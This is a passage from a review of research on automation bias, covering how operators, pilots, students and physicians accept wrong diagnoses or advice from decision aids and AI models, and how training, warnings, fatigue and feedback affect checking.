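But missing advice differs somewhat from a missed alarm. People who are used to getting a diagnosis can presumably see that none has appeared and start working one out. AutoCAMS operators who get no alarm don't know that there is anything to diagnose. In Bahner and colleagues' study, the information group overlooked the first missed alarm about as often as it accepted the false diagnosis, so the results don't show that wrong output is clearly more dangerous under these conditions. Skitka's students, however, followed wrong directives more often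 than they missed events that came without a prompt. How the two failures compare must depend a good deal on how visible a problem is without the aid, and on what people expect. Dixon's students overlooked only about 5% of the faults that their alarm missed, but they had known from the start that it would miss some.

For training, whether a type of error can be reduced matters more than how common it is. After two missed alarms in practice, omission errors dropped sharply at the first opportunity. Neither AutoCAMS experiment reported a comparable result for commission errors, although they appear to be at least as common as omission errors and, in some settings, considerably more common.

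### Practising each function's failures

Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. For an aid like AFIRA, this means practice with missed alarms and false diagnoses, and probably also with false alarms, which neither AutoCAMS experiment included. An aid that recommends actions can also name the right fault but recommend the wrong repair. The number of possible failures grows with the number of functions, and someone has to identify them before operators can practise handling them.

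Trainers may need to take particular care with missed alarms, because operators may never notice a minor fault that goes away by itself. They can therefore work with an aid for years and greatly overestimate how reliably it warns of faults. A simulator session with feedback, like the one Bahner and colleagues used, can show them the faults they overlooked.

It is much less certain that practising false diagnoses prevents commission errors. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, it made people check more thoroughly, but the experiment was too small to establish that it prevented any errors. Only five of the 24 participants made the error. If the participants were evenly divided between the groups, the difference would have been significant on a standard exact test only if all five were in the information group. Even a split of four to one could easily have arisen by chance.

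The size of any benefit also depends on why people accept false diagnoses. Training people to open more readings may do little for those who already open all the readings they need and follow AFIRA anyway. Experiencing a false diagnosis might make these people read the values more attentively, because they have learned that the values can contradict AFIRA. To find out, researchers would need to question trained and untrained participants about the values immediately after a false diagnosis, as Manzey and colleagues did in their second experiment.

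How long the effects last is also uncertain. In AutoCAMS, people who had trained with missed alarms were still watching more closely throughout the first nine faults, or for about an hour. The longest interval in these experiments was a week, and Sauer's results after a week concern a failure people had not trained for and differences in trust that soon vanished. Operators may not meet a failure for months after their training, and every correct alarm and diagnosis in that time will give them another reason to relax. They would probably need to repeat the training, but these experiments don't show how often.

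Failure training could also make people too suspicious of the aid. Few organizations would tolerate two failures in ten faults in an aid they used. Trainees who take that rate as typical will check more than they need to, and may reject correct diagnoses. Suppose again that accepting a false diagnosis makes an operator lose 60 seconds and has no other effect. If the aid is wrong once in five times, a check that would prevent this is worth making if it takes less than 12 seconds. If the aid is wrong once in 100 times, the limit falls to 0.6 seconds. An operator who keeps checking as if the rate were one in five will lose time on nearly every fault. Where errors do little harm, this might lead people to stop using the aid.

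Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust significantly, even if it had no effect on the whole system's performance. A staged failure in a simulator could therefore reduce trust in an aid more than the trainer intended. Closer monitoring also takes time and attention from other tasks. The experience group's additional clicks come to nearly 280 an hour, and Dixon's students did worse at tracking because they were watching the gauge.

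A fair test of failure training would therefore have to record trainees' errors when the aid fails, how often they reject correct diagnoses, how long they take over each fault and how well they do their other work. Trainers could try to limit the distrust by explaining that the aid fails far more often in the simulator than in the plant. Trainees might then adjust their expectations and keep checking, or they might take the explanation as permission to stop.

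## How trust and checking change after failures and successes

Operators learn about an aid mostly from ordinary use, in which correct outputs far outnumber failures. The Berlin group described this learning as two feedback loops, in which successes gradually reduce checking and failures restore it. The group tested this idea in the second of the 2012 experiments, which gives much stronger evidence that failures restore checking than that successes reduce it.

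### The two loops

According to Reichenbach and colleagues, an operator trusts the aid a little more each time she finds that its diagnosis was correct. After several such experiences, she puts less effort into checking. Because the aid is still right, nothing goes wrong, so checking less seems justified and she cuts back further. This can continue for as long as the aid keeps working, which is longer for a more reliable aid. The researchers compare the process to "learned carelessness", a concept from cognitive engineering.

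The opposing loop starts when the operator notices a failure. Her trust falls, so she checks the next diagnoses more fully and becomes more likely to catch another wrong one. The Berlin group expected one failure to outweigh many successes. If a failure and a success counted equally, the next correct diagnosis would restore the trust she had lost.

This expectation goes back to research on a simulated pasteurisation plant. In 1992, Lee and Moray used regression to identify what changed operators' trust, and time-series analysis to derive a "trust transfer function" describing how trust develops over time. The Berlin group cite this work as evidence that even one failure can reduce trust considerably and that trust recovers slowly.

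Slow recovery is what one would expect if trust depends partly on its own previous level. Suppose a failure takes three points off a trust rating, and each correct diagnosis then restores a tenth of whatever is still missing. After n correct diagnoses,

remaining loss = 3 × 0.9ⁿ

which is about 1.8 points after five diagnoses, 0.6 after 15 and 0.4 after 20. The numbers are invented, but they show how a single failure can still affect trust after a long run of successes.

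Operators of the pasteurisation plant who lost trust in the automatic controllers could switch to manual control. Lee and Moray suggested that this choice depended on the operators' trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own ability to control the plant. An AFIRA user gets a diagnosis with every alarm whether she wants it or not, so losing trust can only affect what she does with the diagnosis.

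Both loops also depend on trust influencing how much operators check. Muir and Moray found that operators who trusted the automation more monitored it less. That doesn't show whether trust or monitoring changed first, and other studies have found only modest correlations between the two.

### One early failure in a long session

To test the loops, Manzey and colleagues randomly divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. AFIRA misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for two groups, while the other two saw no failure until the end. Within each pair, one group then worked through five correctly diagnosed faults and the other through 20, before AFIRA gave everyone a false diagnosis. AFIRA had made no mistakes in the short practice run, but the experimenters had told all participants that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

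The researchers tracked trust and checking over time only in the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses. Trust was fairly high in both groups after the practice run. In the group without an early failure, it rose over the first three 30-minute blocks, then fell sharply to slightly below its starting level after the false diagnosis at the end.

In the group with an early failure, trust was still clearly reduced at the end of the first block, after AFIRA had been right five times in a row. Participants did not rate their trust until then, so the immediate loss may have been greater. Their ratings rose over the next two blocks but never reached those of the other group. The ratings dropped again after the false diagnosis at the end, though by less than after the first failure.

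Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. The estimate is rough because the last ratings before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses.

The early failure also affected checking. For the faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly, participants who had experienced the failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The second group therefore skipped about three times as many readings (8.0% against 2.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published test result, is about 1 to 10 percentage points. The more thorough group did not take detectably longer over its checks.

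Neither group's checking changed significantly over the four blocks. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects stated trust, because the early-failure group kept checking almost everything after its trust ratings had returned to their starting level. This is true if one compares the group with its own earlier ratings. But compared with the other group, it had lower trust and checked more throughout, as one would expect if trust governs checking. The experiment can't show which comparison is right.

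The results fit less well with the loop that starts with successes. Trust rose over three blocks in the group without an early failure, so its members should have checked less and less, but their checking did not detectably decline. Perhaps two hours was too short for carelessness to develop, or participants still had the instruction to check everything in mind. Checking did decline in the first 2012 experiment, but only for readings that participants did not need.

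### How many errors the early failure prevented

The last diagnosis was false for everyone, and the groups differed in how many people followed it.

| Early false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Total | 6 of 44 (14%) | 5 of 44 (11%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

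Manzey and colleagues report the difference between nine errors and two as statistically significant (p < .03), but their chi-square test is an approximation that becomes less accurate when errors are rare. By an exact test, chance alone would divide 11 errors between two groups of 44 at least this unevenly 4.9% of the time, just under the usual limit of 5%. That figure would have been about 12% if one more person with an early failure had followed the diagnosis, or about 9% if the other group had made one fewer error.

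The two error rates differ by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 30. An early failure would prevent the error in nearly one person in three at the upper end, but in only about one in 50 at the lower end. It is reasonable to believe that the failure helped, particularly as it also improved checking, but this experiment provides little information about how much.

The benefit also came mostly from the short sessions, where the early failure reduced the errors from six to none. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by a single person, three to two. The protection may fade as the aid keeps working, even though checking does not, or the difference between short and long sessions may be due to chance, which is quite possible with 22 people in a group. The result after 20 correct diagnoses is more relevant than the total to whether one bad experience will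 protect operators for months.

The error rate did not differ significantly with the number of correct diagnoses that preceded the false one. Among people who had seen no early failure, 14% accepted the false diagnosis after 20 correct ones and 27% after five. If success made people careless, the rate should have been higher after 20. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 36 percentage points fewer errors after 20 to 11 points more, so a moderate increase remains possible. Practice could also have hidden an increase, because people who had dealt with 20 faults knew the system better and may more easily have recognized a value that did not fit.

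Practice could also account for part of the early failure's benefit. Participants who sent the wrong repair order then had to work out the real cause, and those who rejected the diagnosis had seen what a contradictory reading looks like. Both groups had learned something about detecting false diagnoses, apart from any loss of trust. An experiment could separate the effect of practice from that of lost trust by having some participants watch AFIRA fail without having to solve the fault, and giving others the same practice in recognizing false diagnoses without implying that AFIRA makes them.

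Reduced checking does not by itself explain who made the error. Manzey and colleagues note that almost everyone without an early failure neglected some of the checking, yet only nine of these 44 people followed the false diagnosis. They take this as a sign that some people are more prone to the error than others, though luck probably played a part too.

### Whether the first failure is the worst

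People may handle an aid's first failure worse than later ones, which researchers call a first-failure effect. The effect would matter most with very reliable aids, whose users may never see a second failure.

The second 2012 experiment provides some of the better evidence for the effect because everyone faced the same last fault, which was the first failure for half of them and the second for the rest. Comparing the same people's first and second failures requires assuming that the two are equally difficult. Bahner and colleagues found that omission errors fell steeply between the first and second missed alarm in participants who had not met one in training, but attributing that fall to the effect depends on this assumption.

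Other results fit the first-failure effect less well. Most participants in that experiment followed AFIRA's first false diagnosis even though it had already missed faults, so the effect may occur separately for each of an aid's functions. Skitka's results are harder to reconcile with the effect, because 23% of the students with an aid followed all six of its wrong directives. If one failure were enough to make people wary, those students should have caught at least some of the later ones.

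These students may never have realized that the first directive was wrong, and people have to notice an aid's first failure for it to change how they treat the second.

### Finding out that an output was wrong

An operator can discover a false diagnosis by checking it before acting, or afterwards, when the repair doesn't work. If p is the share of diagnoses that are false, v the probability that the operator's check exposes a false one, and f the probability that the consequences expose one that the check missed, then

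noticed failure rate = p × [v + (1 − v) × f]

In AutoCAMS, f is close to 1 because the warning light stays red after a wrong repair. An operator who never checks will still find out about nearly every false diagnosis, although too late to avoid the error. If f is 0, consequences reveal nothing and the operator notices only the failures that her checks expose. Suppose an aid is wrong once in every 20 outputs. If her checks expose half of the false diagnoses, she will notice one failure in 40 outputs. If her checks become so careless that they expose only a tenth, she will notice one in 200 and conclude that the aid has improved.

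If people can't see the consequences of an aid's errors, those who don't check its advice may never learn that it failed, which is the experience that would lead them to check again. The Berlin experiments can't show this effect because AutoCAMS participants nearly always found out when the aid was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, from November 2026, comes closer because some of its participants learned the correct answers and others did not. In the first three of its four experiments, students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually the AI model GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In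 the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

The table gives the share of participants who switched to the AI model's answer in that last conversation.

| Experiment | Participants saw the correct answers | Model right every time before | Model right half the time | Model wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
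| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model with a poor record less often. When they did not, its record made no detectable difference. The third experiment provides the strongest evidence, because the researchers randomly decided who would see the answers. The first two ran at different times with different students, and everyone in the fourth saw the answers. (The switching rates were lower in the third experiment because the last question was one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. In the first two, it was one they had been very unsure about.)

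Participants who did not see the answers still noticed some of the model's errors. In the second experiment, those whose model was always right thought it had made fewer mistakes than the other participants thought theirs had. In the first four conversations, where they felt sure of their own answers, participants also resisted false claims more often than true ones. In the third experiment, for example, the model won over 81% of the participants who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they seem to have treated each wrong claim as a separate disagreement and did not conclude that the model was unreliable.

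Even clear feedback reduced people's reliance on the model only gradually. In the first experiment, the model that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and still persuaded 35% in the fourth. At the end, the students who used this model rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% had just accepted its answer to the last question.

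That 61% is odder than it looks, because when there are two possible answers, an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four is almost as useful as one that has always been right, since one can pick the other answer. The students had good reason to keep their own answer, even if they had little confidence in it. But they were not supposed to look anything up, so they had only the conversation and their own knowledge. AFIRA's users could act on their distrust by opening another reading. This may be why their checking stayed high even as their trust recovered, whereas the students' distrust had rather little effect on what they did.

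The experiments also raise a doubt about the loop that starts with successes. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and participants recruited online, the model had no track record in the first conversation, yet it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. After four correct conversations, the figure was 90%, not a significant rise. A fairer comparison, between conversations in which the model was equally likely to be right, suggests a rise from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. If people start out trusting an AI model this much, its successes can add little to their trust, and they have to learn mostly from the failures they find out about.

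The conversations were short and took place in a single session, with no reward for correct answers and a model instructed to mislead. People might learn more from its mistakes if they had something to lose. Feedback in ordinary life is also seldom as clear as seeing the correct answer on a screen.

### Doctors who saw how each patient fared

People can also see all the outcomes without learning that the aid was wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes two experiments in which physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a rare disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

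The labels were meaningless, and in the first experiment 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, on a scale where the correct answer was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

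Of the 223 participants in the two experiments, only the 105 in the first rated how reliable the AI system was. They rated it once, after the last patient, and the average was 3.65 out of 5. With only one rating from each physician, the study can't show that physicians kept rating the system as reliable while evidence against it built up. The ratings did not predict how closely a physician followed the labels.

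Vinas and colleagues argue that the physicians had the information they needed and neglected it. But this information was harder to use than a red warning light, because no single recovery could show that a label was wrong. In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look right. Given how often they gave the drug to each group, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group received an effective drug. To detect the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among only the treated patients in each group.

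Overall recovery rates were the same for both labels in the second experiment, so they can't explain its results. But a physician who treated patients at the average rates would have seen about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after taking the drug, compared with about eight "low sensitivity" patients. People who counted these recoveries without comparing them with recoveries among untreated patients would have reached the same conclusions as these physicians. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients also thought it worked better for those patients. This correlation fits the explanation but can't establish it.

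Following the labels may have been sensible at first. The disease was invented, so the physicians' medical knowledge didn't help, and nobody told them whether the system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have deferred to the system for good reasons, as they would to an established protocol, but think the recoveries should at least have changed their judgements of the drug.

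That criticism is fair for the second experiment, where the drug did not work for anyone, but less convincing for the labels in the first. In the first experiment, a physician who kept perfect records would have had about 27 treated patients with one label and 17 with the other. In samples of this size, chance alone produces a gap of 20 percentage points or more in recovery rates about one time in six. A hospital could easily have shown that the labels were worthless by pooling the records of all 105 physicians, but a single physician might have needed several hundred patients.

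## Workload, fatigue and how much the aid does

The physicians in those experiments had only one task. Many people who use decision aids at work have several, and some are tired or leave most of the job to the aid. One would expect all these conditions to reduce checking, but the evidence that they do is much better for failures that the automation does not signal than for wrong diagnoses and wrong advice.

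### Competing tasks and steady reliability

The first experimental evidence that complacency impairs performance came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had people track a target by hand and manage fuel while an automated system dealt with malfunctions. They had to step in whenever it missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constantly high or low through four 30-minute sessions for some participants and switched between the two levels every 10 minutes for others.

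People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. The difference took about 20 minutes to appear. Average reliability can hardly explain it, since the constant groups included people with both good and poor automation. The steadiness of the automation's performance seems to have mattered more. Steady performance gives people no new reason to look at the gauges, as a sudden decline would.

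In a second experiment, people's only task was to watch the system. They then detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied, so they could evidently recognize failures when they were looking. Comparing the two experiments suggests that the competing tasks alone lowered detection by less than 20 percentage points, and that steady reliability lowered it by about another 50 when people also had those tasks. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different groups of people. But it supports the view that manual tasks draw attention away from the automation, and do so more once people have learned what to expect.

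Even a detection rate of 33% does not prove that people watched too little, because watching less may have been a sensible use of their time. All the failures were silent, and nobody received a wrong diagnosis that they could accept or reject, so the experiment measured omission errors rather than commission errors.

### Being told what is wrong or what to do

The degree of automation is how much of the work an aid takes over, from analysing information to carrying out an action. A cockpit display that reads "ice on tail" leaves the pilot to decide how to respond. If the display gives the response instead, the pilot only has to carry it out and may have less reason to think about whether it is right.

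In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared these two kinds of display, which they call status and command displays. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses, so confusing them is dangerous. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. The displayed information was right only 70% of the time, but the simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls that goes with each kind of ice, so pilots could compare the display with what they felt.

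Both displays helped pilots when they were right and left them worse off than having no display when they were wrong. Pilots without an aid stalled in 30% of cases, compared with 18% for pilots with accurate information and 89% for pilots with inaccurate information. At these rates, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of cases, more often than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

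Wrong information hurt performance most when it came from a command display or concerned an unfamiliar kind of icing. According to Manzey and colleagues, performance dropped mainly because pilots followed the aid when their sensations contradicted it, which means many of their errors were commission errors. Pilots who had several chances to discover that the aid was unreliable also made these errors.

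The difference between the displays is less certain than the harm from wrong information, because each group had only nine pilots. However, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar difference in 2007 in a military command task. They compared an aid that only provided information with three that supported the decision itself to different extents. Wrong advice made people's decisions less accurate than decisions made without an aid. Manzey and colleagues write that accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific decision as the best.

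### Taller trees

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA, Wickens (2021) compared automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The more an aid does, the more it helps when it works and the more it hurts when it fails. Wickens bases this on a meta-analysis, conducted with Manzey and two other colleagues, of studies that varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and worse after a failure. They also knew less about the current situation, although this effect was weak. Wickens cautions that the correlation does not show that lost awareness caused the poor performance.

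One experiment behind the claim used a simulation of a NASA robotic arm. People moved the arm by hand, steered it along a line on the screen that showed the correct path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice with perfect automation, they completed six more trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the line led into a table, and a warning about nearby hazards failed at the same time. The autopilot had produced the best routine performance, but its users now did worst at keeping the arm away from the table and out of a forbidden zone. People with only the line had performed somewhat better in routine operation and lost very little when the line was wrong.

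However, the two aided groups could make different kinds of error. Steering along a wrong line is a commission error. A person supervising an autopilot has to notice that the arm is going the wrong way and take over, which is more like noticing a problem that an alarm missed. So the experiment is good evidence that more automation can make a failure harder to handle, but weaker evidence that it makes people more willing to accept a wrong output.

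The Berlin results don't fit the claim well. The three versions of AFIRA did progressively more of the work, yet their users made similar numbers of commission errors. But with 14 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the most automated version and the simplest runs from about 38 percentage points fewer errors to about 26 points more. An earlier experiment with a similar task (Lorenz and colleagues, 2002) even found that people spent longer checking when the aid did more. Manzey and colleagues consider that result hard to interpret because the most automated aid acted by itself unless the user vetoed it within a fixed time, and practice had strong effects.

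The disagreement may arise because all three versions of AFIRA displayed the same diagnosis. Their users needed the same readings to verify it, and the additional automation mattered only after they had accepted it. A command display shows an action instead of the diagnosis. Pilots have to work out which kind of ice the action is meant for before they can compare it with the shaking of the aircraft, and they may have only seconds. More automation might therefore lead to more commission errors mainly when it hides the judgement that people need to check or leaves them no time to check it, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

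A second experiment that Wickens describes suggests that people handle an aid's errors better when they can see the evidence for themselves. Forty-eight people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks in which it was always right, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to another one. Half the participants had only a standard radar display, which shows traffic from above and makes a conflict during a climb or descent hard to see. They did much worse at this first failure than they had before. The other half also had a side view of the aircraft, which removed most of this drop in performance. Participants with the side view also did slightly better when the aid was right, so seeing the evidence did not reduce the aid's benefit.

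### Tired operators

Earlier research suggested that tired people would check less. After a night without sleep, people doing a similar supervisory task kept up their performance on the main task but sampled less information and neglected side tasks. If they also cut back on checking the aid's diagnoses, they would accept more false ones.

The Berlin group tested this with 32 engineering students. Half used the version of AFIRA that only gave diagnoses, and half used the version that also carried out the actions. Each student did two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake. AFIRA diagnosed 18 faults correctly in each session, then misdiagnosed a 19th in the second session. Half the students had the day session first and half had the night session first, so 16 met the false diagnosis during the day and 16 at night,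 all after 36 correct ones.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 2.44 | 4.67 |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the false diagnosis | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |

The tired students checked more and made fewer commission errors. The version of AFIRA had no detectable effect on either. The checking result is more secure because it compares the same people by day and at night. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in commission errors runs from 7 to 61 percentage points, and one more error at night would have made that difference non-significant on an exact test.

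The order of the sessions also complicates the comparison of errors. Everyone who received the false diagnosis by day had worked at night the week before, and those who received it at night had started with the easier day session. Some of the daytime errors may have come from students who relaxed when the task suddenly felt easy.

The Berlin group's explanation is that the students knew they were more likely to make mistakes and tried harder to avoid them. This agrees with other research in which people took fewer risks after losing sleep. The students rated the night session as more effortful and responded more slowly to the connection symbol, so they seem to have neglected a less important task in order to do the additional checking. Opening readings may also have helped them stay awake. If so, the effect should appear mainly in quiet jobs. At night, users of the most automated version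 also had more trouble going back to diagnosing faults by hand.

One sleepless night is a limited model of fatigue at work. The students knew that the researchers wanted to see how they performed when tired, and they could sleep afterwards. A nurse or plant operator who has been short of sleep for months may be unable to make the same effort, or may not notice that it is needed.

The experiment also adds to the evidence that people who accept a false diagnosis check less. Of the 16 students who received the false diagnosis during the day, the seven who accepted it had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings in that session, while the nine who rejected it had opened 94.9%. These averages include the false diagnosis itself, for which the seven opened 61.5% of the necessary readings and the nine opened all of them. Incomplete checks therefore explain more here than in the first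 2012 experiment, where most people who made the error had opened every necessary reading.

The seven also checked less and less over the session, as one would expect if successes make people careless. The Berlin group did not detect such a decline in its later experiment on early failures, though an average over all participants could hide one that occurred only in people prone to the error. However, the researchers identified these seven by what they did at the end, and a trend in so few people may not appear again.

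### Interruptions and complicated cases

Hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions allows a more direct comparison of omission and commission errors. In an Australian experiment, 120 students in their last two years of medical school prescribed drugs for nine fictitious patients. One drug on each patient's list was unsafe. The software gave a correct alert in three cases and no alerts in another three. In the remaining three, it failed to warn about the unsafe drug and gave a false alert about a safe one.

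Each set of three included a simple case with three drugs, a simple case in which the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation, and a complex case with eight drugs. The students could look up every drug in a reference work, and the researchers told them to trust the reference work over an alert if the two disagreed. Prescribing the unsafe drug counted as an omission error, and withholding the safe one counted as a commission error. The table gives the share of students who made each error.

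| Case | Omission errors, no alerts | Omission errors, faulty alerts | Commission errors, no alerts | Commission errors, faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

The students overlooked about half of the unsafe drugs when they knew that the software was not checking. Correct alerts reduced these omission errors to about 8%, while missing alerts increased them by 29 percentage points. The students rarely withheld the safe drug without an alert, but a false alert increased these commission errors by 57 points, about twice the effect of a missing alert. When the software failed, the students still made more omission errors than commission errors, but many of the omissions would have happened anyway.

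Interruptions and complexity made no significant difference to either error when the alerts were faulty. Commission errors were slightly less common in interrupted and complex cases than in simple ones. With 120 students, the experiment was large enough to detect a big effect, but it may not have put them under much strain. The software interrupted them only once per case and kept their unfinished orders on the screen. Students without alerts missed about as many unsafe drugs in complex cases as in simple ones, which suggests that the complex cases were not much harder.

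The extra drugs also barely made a false alert harder to check, because looking up one drug takes roughly the same work whether the list contains three or eight. In AutoCAMS, people skipped more steps when the check itself took more work. That kind of complexity probably matters more for commission errors than a longer list does.

### Silent failures and visible outputs

None of these conditions has a reliable effect on commission errors. Results conflict on the degree of automation. Tired people made fewer errors in the sleep-loss experiment, but that finding needs repeating. Interruptions and complexity had no detectable effect. Competing tasks combined with steady reliability have a large effect, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it only for failures that the automation missed.

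Competing tasks might matter less for commission errors, because a diagnosis or an alert shows people when to check. Someone too busy to watch the oxygen level all day may still have time to open three readings after an alarm.

The medical students had no second task in most of their cases, and still accepted well over half of the false alerts. People can therefore make commission errors without competing tasks, but such tasks could still make the errors more common. The AutoCAMS experiments can't show whether they do, because the operators always had side tasks. Researchers could find out by giving the same false diagnosis to people with and without those tasks and comparing how many accept it.

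## Warnings, instruction, accountability and confidence displays

Practice with a failing aid requires simulator time and someone to stage the failures and give feedback. It is easier to warn users that the aid can be wrong, hold them responsible for the outcome, or display how likely each output is to be right.

These measures affect different parts of a user's judgment about whether checking an output is worth the effort. A warning can raise the user's estimate of how likely the aid is to be wrong, but it does so for all outputs alike. Accountability gives users more to lose from an error, because they may have to explain it. A confidence display gives a separate probability of error for each output, so users can focus their checking on the doubtful ones.

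### Briefings, prompts and a second crew member

Skitka's NASA report describes another experiment with the simplified flying task, which tested several inexpensive measures together. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they must check every directive. They gave a third group the same order as the second, but also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

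| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 (64%) |
| Students must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| Students must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 (43%) |

Students who heard the explanation followed a third fewer wrong directives than those told only that they could check. Neither the word "Verify" nor the order to check without the explanation made a detectable difference. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the published account, likewise concludes that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

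It is less certain that the explanation worked better than the order alone. Skitka reports a very strong effect of instruction (F = 12.80), but the averages and standard deviations in her report give an F of only about 3.8, assuming 32 crews per type of instruction. The two values could agree only if other factors accounted for most of the variation between crews, and her team found no effect of any other factor. By the recalculation, crews given the explanation with the order still made an average of 1.25 fewer errors than crews merely permitted to check (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1). They also made 0.72 fewer errors than crews given the order alone, but that difference could well be due to chance.

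None of the measures affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Students can easily tell when to verify a directive, but advice to keep watching the gauges between directives is harder to follow while steering.

Adding a second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error. In this experiment, an average of 54% of the six wrong directives were followed. If each member of a pair had independently followed that share, and either could have stopped the other, the pair would have followed only 29%, or fewer than two. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and both students read the same directive at the same time, so it could mislead them both. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in groups.

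Kathleen Mosier and others tested professional aircrews in a parallel study, published in 2001 as *Aircrews and Automation Bias*. Neither a briefing about the errors nor the prompts had a detectable effect. All the crews had two members, so the study provided no direct comparison with pilots flying alone. Pilots already learn to cross-check their instruments, so the briefing may have contained little that was new to them. The evidence that a briefing reduces commission errors therefore comes from one experiment with students.

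### Training doctors to judge AI output

Even a much longer course does not fully protect doctors from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional references and prepared suggestions from the AI model GPT-4o. The researchers left the suggestions unchanged for half of the physicians and deliberately inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

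Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original suggestions and 73.3% with the partly flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnoses were accurate 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

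These averages include three cases in which both groups had the original suggestions. If the groups did equally well on those, first-choice accuracy on the other three was about 62% in the group with flawed advice, so the physicians seem to have resisted the planted errors more than half the time. However, NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so those who read the flawed suggestions probably scored below 62%.

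The 14-point difference may not have come entirely from physicians accepting wrong advice. Those given a flawed suggestion also missed out on a correct one, which might have helped them with a difficult case. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 25 points, or the same 14. To find out, the researchers could have randomly assigned some doctors to take the course before the test and others to take it afterwards. The result does show that these doctors were still vulnerable to clinically significant errors after 20 hours of instruction, which included practical topics such as prompt writing. That is a reason not to treat a certificate in AI literacy as proof that someone can supervise an AI model.

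### Showing people a model's limitations

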